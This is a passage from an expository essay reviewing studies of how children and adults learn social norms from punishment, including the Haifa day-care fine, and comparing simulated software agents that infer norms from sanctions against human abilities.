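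The corrections sometimes worked. Of the 188 players with a mismatched partner, 20 switched to the other child's rule. In those pairs, the watching child had intervened an average of about 22 times, compared with about nine in the other pairs. The players who switched may have accepted that they were wrong, or they may just have wanted the corrections to stop. They were also the targets of the corrections, and the experiment included no third child who could learn by watching. According to Medical Xpress (2021), the researchers next want to find out whether children learn how to react to rule-breaking from the adults and older children around them.

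### Paying to punish

A child gives up almost nothing by telling another child that she is playing wrongly. In *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment*, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020) studied what 603 children aged four to fourteen in six societies did when they had to give something up to punish someone.

Each child heard about someone who had chosen between keeping two tokens and sharing them equally with another person. The child had three tokens of her own and could give up one to take one from that person. Beforehand, she watched one of three versions of a video in which a local adult explained what was right. In the first, the adult said that keeping both tokens was wrong and that it was good to take a token from anyone who did so. In the second, the adult said that sharing was wrong and that sharers deserved to lose a token. In the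 third, the adult said that every choice was "ok".

| Place | Children | Punished keeping reliably more than sharing (neutral video) | Videos changed how often children punished keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, Germany | 110 | Yes | No |
| La Plata, Argentina | 111 | Yes | Yes |
| Phoenix, United States | 140 | Yes | Yes |
| Pune, India | 149 | Yes | Yes |
| Shuar, Ecuador | 32 | No | No |
| Wichí, Argentina | 61 | No | No |

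In societies where children punished the person who kept everything more than the person who shared, the difference became reliable at nine or ten. From about age eight, the videos affected how often children punished keeping. They did not change how often children punished sharing in any society, although the children could correctly say which choices the adult had called good to punish.

House and colleagues think that children weighed what the adult said against what they already believed. Berlin children may have been so sure about punishing selfishness that a video could add nothing, while children everywhere may have been sure that sharers don't deserve punishment. Similarly, in the imaginary villages, punishing a plainly harmless act barely changed anyone's opinion of it. But the researchers proposed this explanation after the fact and did not measure how sure the children were. The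 results for the Shuar and Wichí are weak evidence because they come from only 93 children, aged six to thirteen and split between three videos.

The same children had earlier played a sharing game after watching a nearly identical video about sharing, and that video changed how much they shared in all six societies. So the Berlin, Shuar and Wichí children did not simply ignore the adult. People can evidently pass on a norm without also passing on a norm about punishing those who break it.

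The adult in the video stated a rule but did not punish anyone, so the experiment concerns how people come to punish rather than what observers learn from them. Even so, it implies that a small child will seldom see another child give something up to punish a stranger. A six-year-old probably learns from adults whatever she learns from punishment, as opposed to nagging.

McAuliffe, Jordan and Warneken (2015), in *Costly third-party punishment in young children*, found that six-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, punished unfair proposals more than fair ones, though less if they had to give something up to do so. McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues (2025), in *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing*, used the same task with 535 children aged five to fifteen in Canada, India, Peru, Uganda, the United States and Vanuatu. The children decided whether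 to allow or cancel another child's division of six sweets. In all six countries they cancelled selfish divisions more often than equal ones, without anyone telling them what was right.

The widest gap was within one country, Vanuatu. Children on the mostly urban island of Efate often cancelled selfish divisions, whereas children at a rural site on Tanna rarely cancelled any division. Age is unlikely to explain the difference, because the Tanna children were about two years older on average, and older children in most of the other countries punished selfishness more. McAuliffe and colleagues point to findings that adults in larger communities also punish more as third parties.

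This is compatible with the sorting game, in which rural children corrected others at least as much as city children did, because telling a playmate what she is doing wrong is very different from taking sweets from a child one has never met. The Wichí, who took part in two of the studies, corrected peers about as often as most other groups did but showed no reliable tendency to give up something of their own to punish selfishness. Children in small communities may therefore often hear people object to what others do but rarely see anyone penalized for it.

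In the other five countries, the researchers also asked the children what was right. About 96 per cent of answers condemned keeping all six sweets, and 96 per cent favoured a bystander who stepped in over one who did nothing. The children answered after playing the game, which may have shaped their answers. The researchers had no time to ask these questions in Vanuatu. The Tanna children may have thought the selfish child did nothing wrong, or that it was none of their business.

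Where people think it rude to interfere, silence about an act is poor evidence that nobody minds it. If adults on Tanna behave as the children did in the game, a child there should learn less from silence than a child on Efate.

Surprisingly, children in Uganda were more likely to punish selfishness if they had to give up a sweet to do it. McAuliffe and colleagues speculate that making a sacrifice gives a person the standing to intervene in somebody else's quarrel. If so, societies could differ in whether they see the same punishment as meddling or as a matter of principle.

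Children also seem to learn which offences to take seriously. In exploratory analyses, Arini (2025) found that children were more concerned about disloyalty than unfairness. Older children punished unfairness less severely than younger children did, but punished disloyalty about as severely.

### How often bystanders step in

In these experiments, a researcher shows a child a misdeed and gives her a way to respond to it. On a playground, she may not see the misdeed or have an easy way to respond.

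In 2010, Gordon Ingram and Jesse Bering published observations of tattling at two preschools in Belfast. When the children talked to adults about what their classmates did, they mostly reported broken rules, and the reports were mostly true. But observational work cited by Hardecker and colleagues suggests that young children tattle almost entirely on their own behalf. A teacher who responds to tattling is a third party, but she has usually heard only from the victim, and other children may see her scold a child without having seen what that child did.

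Adults often punish indirectly too. *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020) followed 257 people and collected 1,507 reports of how they responded when someone broke a norm. People were more likely to confront the offender if they were the victim, had more power or valued the offender more. They were more likely to gossip if the violation was severe or disgusted them, or if they had less power or valued the offender less.

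The sanctions an observer sees are therefore a skewed sample. Victims are overrepresented, and Chen and colleagues argue that their reactions are less informative about norms than those of bystanders. Powerful people are also overrepresented, and some of them, like teachers, punish because it is their job. People tend to discuss severe violations behind the offender's back, although these might be expected to teach observers the most.

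People confront those they value, which partly makes up for how little enforcement there is to learn from. The adults in the imaginary villages learned most from an authority who punished a friend.

Gossip can also teach a norm, perhaps better than a scolding can, because the speaker normally says what the person did. The listener learns that the speaker disapproves and expects her to disapprove too. She may also learn to expect a penalty for doing the same, since people who gossip about others will presumably gossip about her. Avoidance teaches much less, because a child who sees that nobody plays with Tom has to guess why.

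How much of each kind of enforcement a child encounters probably varies between societies. Kanngiesser and colleagues cite a survey in which German adults thought it less appropriate to confront a norm-breaker than Indian and Argentinian adults did, and more appropriate to gossip or do nothing. This fits the reticence of the Leipzig children, who could have picked it up from the adults around them, though two matching differences between countries don't prove that.

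### Do experiments exaggerate punishment?

The psychologist Michael McCullough and his colleagues think researchers have greatly overestimated how willing people are to punish on behalf of strangers. In a typical money game, the third player can only keep her money or spend it on punishment. Participants can guess what the game is about, and may punish because they think a decent person is supposed to.

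Eric Pedersen, William McAuliffe and McCullough tried to remove this pressure in five experiments published in 2018. Participants could retaliate after someone insulted either them, a friend or a stranger, without any hint that they should. They punished people who insulted them and, to a lesser degree, people who insulted a friend. When the victim was a stranger, they became somewhat angry but generally did not punish.

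Members of the same group then asked 1,294 people in the United States and Japan about real conflicts they had witnessed. When people did not care about the victim's welfare, they punished in only 1 to 2 per cent of cases. They may have forgotten minor punishments, such as a sharp look or a muttered remark, but they would have to have forgotten many for the true rate to match those seen in games.

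*Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit* attributes even the punishment in games to self-interest. On this account, people punish to protect themselves, because they evolved in small groups where someone who mistreated one person might well mistreat another. Someone who punishes for this reason is expressing a view about the offender, and not necessarily about a norm.

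Some evidence from children suggests that participants don't just do what the researcher seems to want. In House and colleagues' experiment, an adult in a video told some children that it was good to take a token from a person who had shared equally. Children eager to please should have taken the token, but the video made no difference. In the sorting game, the watching children objected repeatedly although nobody had asked them to do anything, though they had little else to think about while sitting across a table from someone playing the game wrong.

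The 2026 review *Children's Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* attributes young children's punishment to a belief in equality, a wish to see wrongdoers punished and an effort to ease the victim's distress. In this account, self-protection becomes a motive only later.

I find the review's case about motives fairly persuasive, but it doesn't answer the objection that third-party punishment is rare. Children may sincerely want wrongdoers punished and still do nothing on most days, because the offender is bigger or an adult is nearby. McCullough's group has good evidence that adults seldom punish on behalf of strangers, but the review could still be right that children mean it when they punish.

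Children can still learn norms where disinterested punishment is rare, because parents and teachers correct the children they are responsible for. A girl at nursery can hear "No! Not there!" many times a week without ever seeing a passer-by go out of their way to punish someone. But she rarely sees a sanction from someone with no stake in the matter, which theorists consider the best kind of evidence.

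### When the sanction is a fine

Outside the laboratory, researchers can sometimes watch what happens when an authority introduces or removes a sanction. The best-known case is a 1998 experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini at ten Israeli day-care centres. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and if they were late, a teacher had to wait. After counting late parents for four weeks, the researchers had six of the centres announce a fine of ten shekels, less than three dollars, for each child collected at least ten minutes late.

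Over the next few weeks, the number of late parents at those centres nearly doubled. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but lateness stayed high for the rest of the study. Lateness hardly changed at the four centres that never had a fine.

If parents only wanted to avoid losing money, the fine should not have made them come late more often. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations of why it did. Parents may not have known beforehand what the centre would do to someone who was always late, and perhaps feared that it would ask them to take their child elsewhere. They learned from the small fine that nothing so bad would happen. Alternatively, parents may have thought of the teacher's waiting as a kindness that they shouldn't abuse, then come to see it as a service with a price when the fine began, and as a free service when the fine ended.

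The first explanation is that parents learned to expect a milder penalty, and the second is that they gave up a rule. Lateness would rise and stay high under either explanation, so counting late parents can't distinguish them. Parents who came late and met several others at the gate may also have concluded that lateness was normal, which would keep it high whatever had started it.

The fine of about three dollars was evidence that lateness was only a minor offence. Similarly, when people judged acts in the imaginary villages, they considered a mildly punished act less wrong than a harshly punished one. The money also went to the centre, and Xiao found that people stop seeing punishment as a sign of a broken norm when the punisher can profit from it.

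Some Swiss cantons once imposed small, symbolic fines for not voting. When cantons repealed the fines, turnout fell, by 6 to 10 per cent according to one summary of the research. In a 2007 analysis, the economist Patricia Funk took this as evidence that a law can influence people by expressing what is right, not only by penalizing them.

A small fine undermined a norm in Haifa and seemed to support one in Switzerland. In each case, people may have responded more to what the change implied about the rule than to the money. The fine in Haifa replaced a vague obligation with a definite and low price. The Swiss fine belonged to a law that called voting a duty, and repealing that law meant announcing that voting was no longer a duty.

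It is hard to be sure of that for the Swiss voters. The fine was a token amount, so fear of losing the money can explain little of the turnout. But some people may have disliked the embarrassment of being fined, and others may have voted because they expected their neighbours to. Cantons also choose when to repeal a law, and they may do it when fewer citizens believe in the duty to vote anyway, in which case some of the fall in turnout would have happened without the repeal.

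Tom Lane, Daniele Nosenzo and Silvia Sonderegger avoided this problem in a 2023 paper by measuring norms directly, in experiments with about 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China. Many laws set a somewhat arbitrary threshold, such as the blood alcohol limit for drivers. A driver just over the limit has behaved almost exactly like one just under it, so if people judge the two very differently, the law is the most likely reason. Participants read about acts on either side of such thresholds, judged how socially acceptable they were, and earned money for matching others' judgments. They rated barely illegal acts as less acceptable than nearly identical legal ones.

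No participant risked a penalty, so fear of punishment can't explain the difference. The paper's proposed explanation is that people care what their behaviour suggests about them, and that breaking even an arbitrary law makes a person look less considerate. But participants were paid for reporting the shared view, so the experiments show that laws affect what people believe others accept, but not whether laws change what people accept themselves. They also don't separate the effect of a law's wording from that of its penalties, because these laws normally come with both.

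A more basic limitation of field data is that they usually record what people did, and as with the girl and the window sill, people often do the same thing whichever lesson they learned. Removing the sanction should reveal the difference, as when the teacher goes home. But in the field, parents who hear that a fine has ended, or voters who hear that a duty to vote has ended, also learn something about the rule from the change, which makes it hard for researchers to tell what they believed before.

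Such data also don't show who learned by watching. The parents in Haifa mostly learned of the fine from an announcement, and few could have seen anyone pay it. To study observers, researchers could post the announcement at some centres and let parents at others learn of the fine by seeing another parent fined at the gate. They could then ask all the parents, in private, whether it is wrong to keep a teacher waiting, and record whether any of them said so to a late parent.

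## Computer programs that learn norms from sanctions, compared with people

Researchers know all the input a simulated observer has received because they supplied it, but outside the laboratory they seldom know what a person saw before changing her mind about a rule.

Computer scientists have used simulations to build programs that learn norms by observation. They fill a small artificial world with software agents, simulated characters that choose their own actions, and add newcomers that don't know the rules. A newcomer has to infer the rules from what the others do and, in most of this work, from whom they sanction. The aim is usually practical, since programmers can't foresee every local custom an agent will meet when it bids in online auctions or drives on public roads.

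### Counting what comes before a scolding

Bastin Tony Roy Savarimuthu and colleagues developed one of the earliest methods for learning norms from sanctions. Their 2013 paper *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* describes a simulated park where agents walk about, eat and sometimes drop litter, and a few agents shout at the litterers. An observing agent records what the agents near it do and has a built-in list of events that count as sanctions, such as shouting or head-shaking. It therefore doesn't have to work out what counts as disapproval, whereas the 18-month-olds in Repacholi and Meltzoff's experiments had to read disapproval from a stranger's face and voice.

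Each time one agent sanctions another, the program stores the last few events between them, for example the last three, as an episode. It then calculates the share of episodes in which each act occurs and keeps the acts whose share reaches a threshold. In the paper's worked example of ten episodes, eating and littering each occur in all ten and moving occurs in four. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the program lists eating and littering as possible prohibitions and drops moving. It also lists sequences, such as eating and then littering.

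If the punishers object only to litter, eating still gets a perfect score, because agents drop litter after they eat and counting alone can't separate the two. So the program asks a nearby agent about each candidate norm in turn. The paper argues that this is safer than asking for the rules on arrival, because an agent with a short list is harder to mislead, although a liar can still confirm a false candidate.

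Much of the agents' learning comes from asking other agents. In a society of 100 agents, four of which punished litterers, every agent had identified the norm by step 91 when they could ask only punishers, and by step 7 when they could ask anyone who already had the norm.

The same approach can find obligations, such as tipping in a restaurant, where people are sanctioned for failing to do something. The program compares the customers a waiter shouted at with those he left alone, and looks for an act missing from the first group.

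The program learns something closest to the expectation of a penalty. If an agent rechecks a norm and finds no sanctions, it deletes the norm. In one simulation, two punishers objected to litter and two to eating, and they wandered between four societies. The last punishers left one of these societies around steps 440 and 463, and by step 560 no agent there had either norm, partly because agents had deleted them and partly because newcomers had arrived without them. The paper acknowledges that sanctions can also stop because everybody obeys. An agent that then deletes the norm may be scolded and have to relearn it.

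The punishers act on what the paper calls personal norms, so an agent that dislikes seeing others eat can give a whole society a "rule" against eating. In another simulation, litterers who could choose between two societies moved to the one without punishers, and they moved sooner if they could infer norms. The girl in the nursery would be doing much the same if she waited for the easygoing assistant before putting a block on the sill.

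The program also assumes rather readily that a norm exists. In one version, whenever an agent finds no norm, it lowers its threshold by five percentage points and tries again. But the program copes well with norms that differ from place to place. An observer that moved back and forth between two societies learned a ban on eating in one and a ban on littering in the other. When agents remembered the norms of places they had left, an average of 77 per cent of the agents in a society knew its norm, compared with 47 per cent when they kept no such memory.

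### Scoring every possible rule

A program that learns only from sanctions has little evidence in a society where nearly everyone follows the norms. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues therefore used both sanctions and ordinary conduct as evidence in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016). Their agents travel through a network of 35 places, and all the rules concern routes. A rule might forbid a place altogether, or require an agent that reaches one place to go to a particular place next.

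The program lists every rule of this sort that is possible in the network. For each one it keeps the odds that the rule exists, compared with there being no rules at all. The odds start at 0.5, which means that each rule is half as likely as no rules. After watching a journey, the program updates them, using Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of what happened if the rule exists ÷ probability of what happened if there are no rules)

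Cranefield and colleagues set in advance that other agents notice 99 per cent of violations, sanction 99 per cent of those they notice, and sanction 1 per cent of steps for reasons unrelated to any norm. When an agent breaks a candidate rule, the chance of a sanction is therefore 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, if the rule exists, and 0.01 if there are no rules. A single sanction multiplies the odds that the rule exists, rather than that there are no rules, by 98, from 0.5 to 49.

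If an agent breaks the candidate rule and nobody reacts, the program divides the odds that the rule holds by about 50. That is reasonable where enforcement is nearly certain, but it would be a bad mistake on the island of Tanna, where McAuliffe and colleagues found that children rarely punished anyone.

The program also learns from the routes that travellers take. Suppose four routes lead to a place and a candidate rule forbids two of them. The program assumes that 99 per cent of travellers obey the rule if it exists. The chance that a traveller takes a particular permitted route is then 0.99 × ½ + 0.01 × ¼, or about 0.5, compared with 0.25 if there are no rules. Each such journey roughly doubles the odds that the rule exists, so six or seven journeys on permitted routes raise the odds about as much as one sanction does.

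Cranefield and colleagues measured the program's precision, the share of its planned journeys that break none of the true rules, and its recall, the share of permitted journeys that it treats as allowed. An overcautious program has low recall. When agents broke rules 1 per cent of the time, recall rose from 43 per cent after one journey to 86 per cent after five and 96 per cent after twenty. Precision barely changed, from 63 per cent after one journey to 65 per cent after twenty. The program had mostly learned which places it didn't need to avoid, and about a third of its planned journeys still broke a rule. By design it adopted the 18 rules it rated most likely, although the scenario had only seven.

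In the same test, the mining method had a recall of 5 per cent after twenty journeys, because it treated nearly everything as forbidden. The comparison probably favours the Bayesian program, since the researchers wrote the true rules in that program's format. They also don't seem to have let the mining method ask other agents, which is how it normally rules out false candidate norms.

The Bayesian program also learned when there were no sanctions to see. When agents broke rules 30 per cent of the time, seeing sanctions improved its precision but lowered its recall, perhaps because the occasional unjustified sanction made it avoid harmless routes. (In their conclusion, Cranefield and colleagues write that sanctions improved recall, but their results show the reverse.)

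### Rewarding agents for punishing as the group does

The learners in these two projects work out rules but never enforce them. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) designed agents that learn rules and also enforce them. Each agent has a classifier, a neural network that learns from examples to estimate how likely the group is to punish what the agent sees. The agents do not start with a list of possible rules.

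The examples come from a public record. Whenever one agent is close enough to "zap" another, the record includes what the first agent saw and whether it fired. If it did not fire, that counts as approval. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce its error, which for each example is

−log(p) if the agent fired, or −log(1 − p) if it did not

where p is the classifier's estimate that it would fire. If an agent fires and the estimate was 0.9, the error is only 0.1, but if the estimate was 0.1, the error is 2.3.

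A separate network chooses the agent's actions and learns by trial and error which ones bring the most reward. An agent loses reward if others zap it too often. It gets a bonus for zapping another agent when its own classifier estimates the chance of punishment at 50 per cent or more, and a penalty twice as large when the estimate is lower. The agents therefore somewhat resemble the conformist punishers in the experiment by Li and colleagues, who punished more if others did.

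In one game, sixteen agents shared a field of red, green and blue berries. The more of the field one colour covered, the faster berries of that colour grew, so the group did best if everyone planted the same colour. But planting took time that an agent could have spent eating. Half the agents got double reward from red berries and the other half from green ones. Agents took on the colour of the berry they had last planted and could turn grey after eating, so others could often see who was not contributing.

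Groups with the classifier and the bonus concentrated more on one colour and earned more reward overall than groups without them, even after subtracting the reward they lost from being zapped. They did not zap more in this game, so the gain must have come from whom they zapped. Agents that planted the wrong colour, or none, were at greater risk of being zapped. Some groups, however, settled on blue, which no agent preferred. Vinitsky and colleagues explain that the bonus strengthens whatever pattern of punishment happens to arise early on.

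They point out that this makes the agents more like people, whose norms can also be arbitrary or harmful. It is less desirable in software meant for practical tasks.

Keeping a learned norm was hard. The researchers had to stop the classifier from learning after 50 million steps. In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, they let it keep learning, and the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell, possibly because the agents had stopped doing the forbidden thing, so the classifier received no more examples of it and stopped classifying it as forbidden. When the researchers trained each classifier only on sanctions its own agent had witnessed, groups did better than those without a classifier but worse than those with the public record.

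### Learning from what others leave alone

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) describes a program that learns norms without sanctions. It uses an idea similar to the one in the study of how adults infer norms about trays and litter, which Tan also co-wrote. Agents gather apples near a river that gradually becomes polluted. Some have their own territory, and some look like cleaners. A newcomer assumes that everyone else wants apples but follows a shared set of rules. If an agent walks past a neighbour's apples, a rule against taking them explains this better than the agent's own interests do.

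A prohibition names an action and a forbidden result, such as moving onto a square that has apples and belongs to someone else. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner must clean the river within 20 steps when it is more than 30 per cent polluted. The newcomer uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate rule.

Agents also have a built-in cost for breaking a rule, which counts in proportion to how sure they are that the rule exists. If an apple is worth 1 and breaking the rule costs 2, an agent should leave the apple alone once it is more than 50 per cent sure of the rule. (To save computation, the agents actually follow any rule whose probability passes a threshold, or act for a while on a set of rules drawn at random according to their probabilities.)

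Oldenburg and Tan report that their agents learned norms with orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn from sanctions by trial and error. Norms also persisted when novices gradually replaced experienced agents, and groups that began with different beliefs about the rules came to agree.

Oldenburg and Tan have each learner assume that everybody else already knows the rules, because working out what each agent believes about them would be much harder. The weakness of this assumption is that a novice surrounded by other novices will mistake their guesses for knowledge. Roberts, Ho and Gelman found that children treat what a group does as what its members should do, which is a similar mistake.

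Of the four programs, this one behaves most like a person who has accepted a rule, because the built-in penalty for breaking it applies even when nobody could punish the agent. But the agents learn only what the rules are. The researchers supplied the motive to follow them, just as Vinitsky and colleagues supplied the motive to enforce. Heyes disagrees with Schmidt and Rakoczy about how people acquire those motives, and a program that has them from the start can't settle that disagreement.

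### Six abilities

The human studies suggest six tests for such programs:

- Learning from a few cases. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues found that three-year-olds inferred a norm from one deliberate act.
- Learning a rule where no sanction occurs, as those children did and as the adults in Tan and Ong's study did from seeing someone return a tray.
- Extending a rule to a new act. Hardecker and Tomasello's three-year-olds objected when someone broke a norm in a new way, and the adults in Zhang and colleagues' study rejected splits on which they had received no feedback.
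- Discounting a biased or profiting punisher, as adults did in the experiments of Radkani and colleagues and of Xiao.
- Telling harm from mere dislike. Adults in the alien studies by Bregant, Caruso and Shaw judged a punished act more harmful and a disliked act more disgusting.
- Enforcing the rule on others, as three-year-olds did when Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello had a puppet play a game wrongly.

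In the table, "shown" means that the published results demonstrate the ability. "Not shown" means that the program did badly at it or has no means of doing it, and "not tested" means that the published design and results do not establish whether the program has it.

| Ability | *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* | Cranefield and colleagues | Vinitsky and colleagues | Oldenburg and Tan |
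|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from a few cases | Not shown, in the test by Cranefield and colleagues | Shown | Not shown | Shown |
| Learning a rule where no sanction occurs | Not shown | Shown | Not shown | Shown |
| Extending a rule to a new act | Not shown | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Discounting a biased or profiting punisher | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not tested (no punishers) |
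| Telling harm from mere dislike | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not tested (no punishers) |
| Enforcing the rule on others | Not tested | Not tested | Shown | Not tested |

The two Bayesian programs do best on the first two abilities because they start with assumptions about how rule-followers behave and a list of possible rules, so each observation eliminates many possibilities. The agents of Vinitsky and colleagues start with neither, which is why they need millions of steps. A three-year-old who infers a rule from one act also draws on three years with people who follow rules and correct each other.

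The row on new acts partly reflects how the programs represent rules. The mining program treats "eat" and "litter" as unrelated labels, so a ban on one implies nothing about any other act. In the program by Cranefield and colleagues, a ban on a place covers every route through it, even routes nobody has taken, but not the place next door. Oldenburg and Tan's rules refer to kinds of thing, such as "apples on someone else's land", so they apply at once to a square that the agent has never visited. A neural network like that of Vinitsky and colleagues might respond to a new scene as it would to an old one that looks similar. However, it receives only a single image of each scene, so it can learn only norms whose violations leave a visible mark.

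### One punishment, read by a program and by a doubter

Suppose the girl at the nursery knows that her teacher scolds children for nearly everything. This morning the teacher scolds a boy for putting a block on the window sill.

The doubter from the earlier worked example, who was only 20 per cent sure that the punisher was fair, thinks such a scolding is about 1.4 times as likely if the act is wrong as if it is harmless. The program of Cranefield and colleagues starts with odds of 0.5 for each of its rules. If the doubter starts with the same odds that the act is wrong, the scolding raises them to 0.72. It raises the trusting observer's odds to 2.6 and the program's to 49, which implies far more trust in the teacher than even the trusting observer has.

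The gap widens if the teacher scolds two more children for the same thing. The program's odds rise to nearly half a million to one, while the doubter's rise to about 1.1 to 1. Each later scolding multiplies the doubter's odds by only about 1.2, because a teacher who has scolded one child for a harmless act will probably scold the next one for it too.

The program allows for sanctions that have nothing to do with a norm, but it sets their rate at 1 per cent for everybody. If the rate for this teacher were 60 per cent, the same formula would multiply the odds that a rule exists by less than 1.7 per scolding, close to the doubter's figure. A simple fix, in principle, would be for the program to learn a separate rate for each enforcer from the same scoldings it uses to learn the rules. The model by Radkani and colleagues already does something like this, although they built it to explain people's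 judgements, not to run an agent.

Cranefield and colleagues propose a related improvement for future work, in which the program would take trust into account by giving less weight to sanctions from an agent that keeps sanctioning others known to be trustworthy. This resembles how the four-year-olds in Kenward and Östh's study responded to an adult doll that punished the victim of an attack.

The mining program would list "block on the sill" as a candidate after one scolding, along with whatever else the boy had just been doing. It could reach the right answer by asking another child. But in the simulations an agent can confirm a norm just by hearing of it from another agent, so one bad-tempered punisher's view can spread unquestioned through the whole group.

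The more serious problem for Vinitsky and colleagues' agents is that a punisher can gain by punishing. An agent that zaps a rival can take the berries while the rival is frozen. The record still counts the zap as disapproval, and the classifier learns from it. The researchers suspect that the early pattern may have been as simple as "zap an agent if it might compete with you over a visible berry". The bonus would then encourage every agent to do the same, and selfish zapping would become a norm. Adults in Xiao's experiment, by contrast, discounted punishment that benefited the punisher. It isn't clear how far selfish zapping became a norm in the simulations, because the classifier's rule isn't written out in words, and the groups did better with the classifier than without it.

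The row on harm and dislike is simpler to explain. The programs never receive the information that people use to tell a harmful act from an unpopular one, such as the kind of reaction or whether somebody is crying. The mining program puts shouting and head-shaking in the same category, Cranefield and colleagues use one symbol for every sanction, and Vinitsky and colleagues' agents can punish only by zapping.

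### What the programs were for

Not all of these gaps are failures. The 2013 mining paper states that it does not model how people learn norms. Its purpose is to help a software agent fit in and avoid penalties, and such an agent has little need to judge the punisher's motives. In the earlier worked example, the trusting and the doubting observer made almost the same prediction about whether the punisher would punish the act again. Counting sanctions is a reasonable way to predict them, but it goes wrong when a program applies what it learned in another place or starts punishing others because of it.

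Some of the human abilities also lead to mistakes. Small children sometimes protest when someone breaks a "rule" that an adult has visibly made up on the spot, which a program that waits for a sanction would not do. But programs can also assume too many rules. Cranefield and colleagues' program adopted 18 instead of seven.

All four programs are also older than today's large language models, which learn from text that includes many accounts of people scolding each other and arguing about whether the scolding was fair. The gaps in the table may therefore not apply to these models. A researcher could test this by giving a language model the stories about Paji and Tudo unchanged, with Paji as Tudo's ally in one version and his competitor in another.

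A rule with no direct benefit may help a group learn to enforce useful ones. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster and colleagues (2022) simulated agents that foraged for berries, including a poisonous kind whose harm was delayed. Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berries better when others punished those who ate them. The group did better still when the researchers added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. The extra taboo gave agents more practice at enforcing rules, which helped them enforce the taboo on the poisonous berry.

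The researchers decided in advance which acts were taboo, so the agents had to learn only how to enforce the taboos and comply with them. The simulation also had a useful taboo alongside the pointless one. A society with only pointless taboos would spend effort on enforcement and gain little from it. If practice helps children in the same way, telling off a puppet for playing "daxing" wrongly could prepare them to object to something that matters, but a simulation of berry-eating agents can't show that it does.
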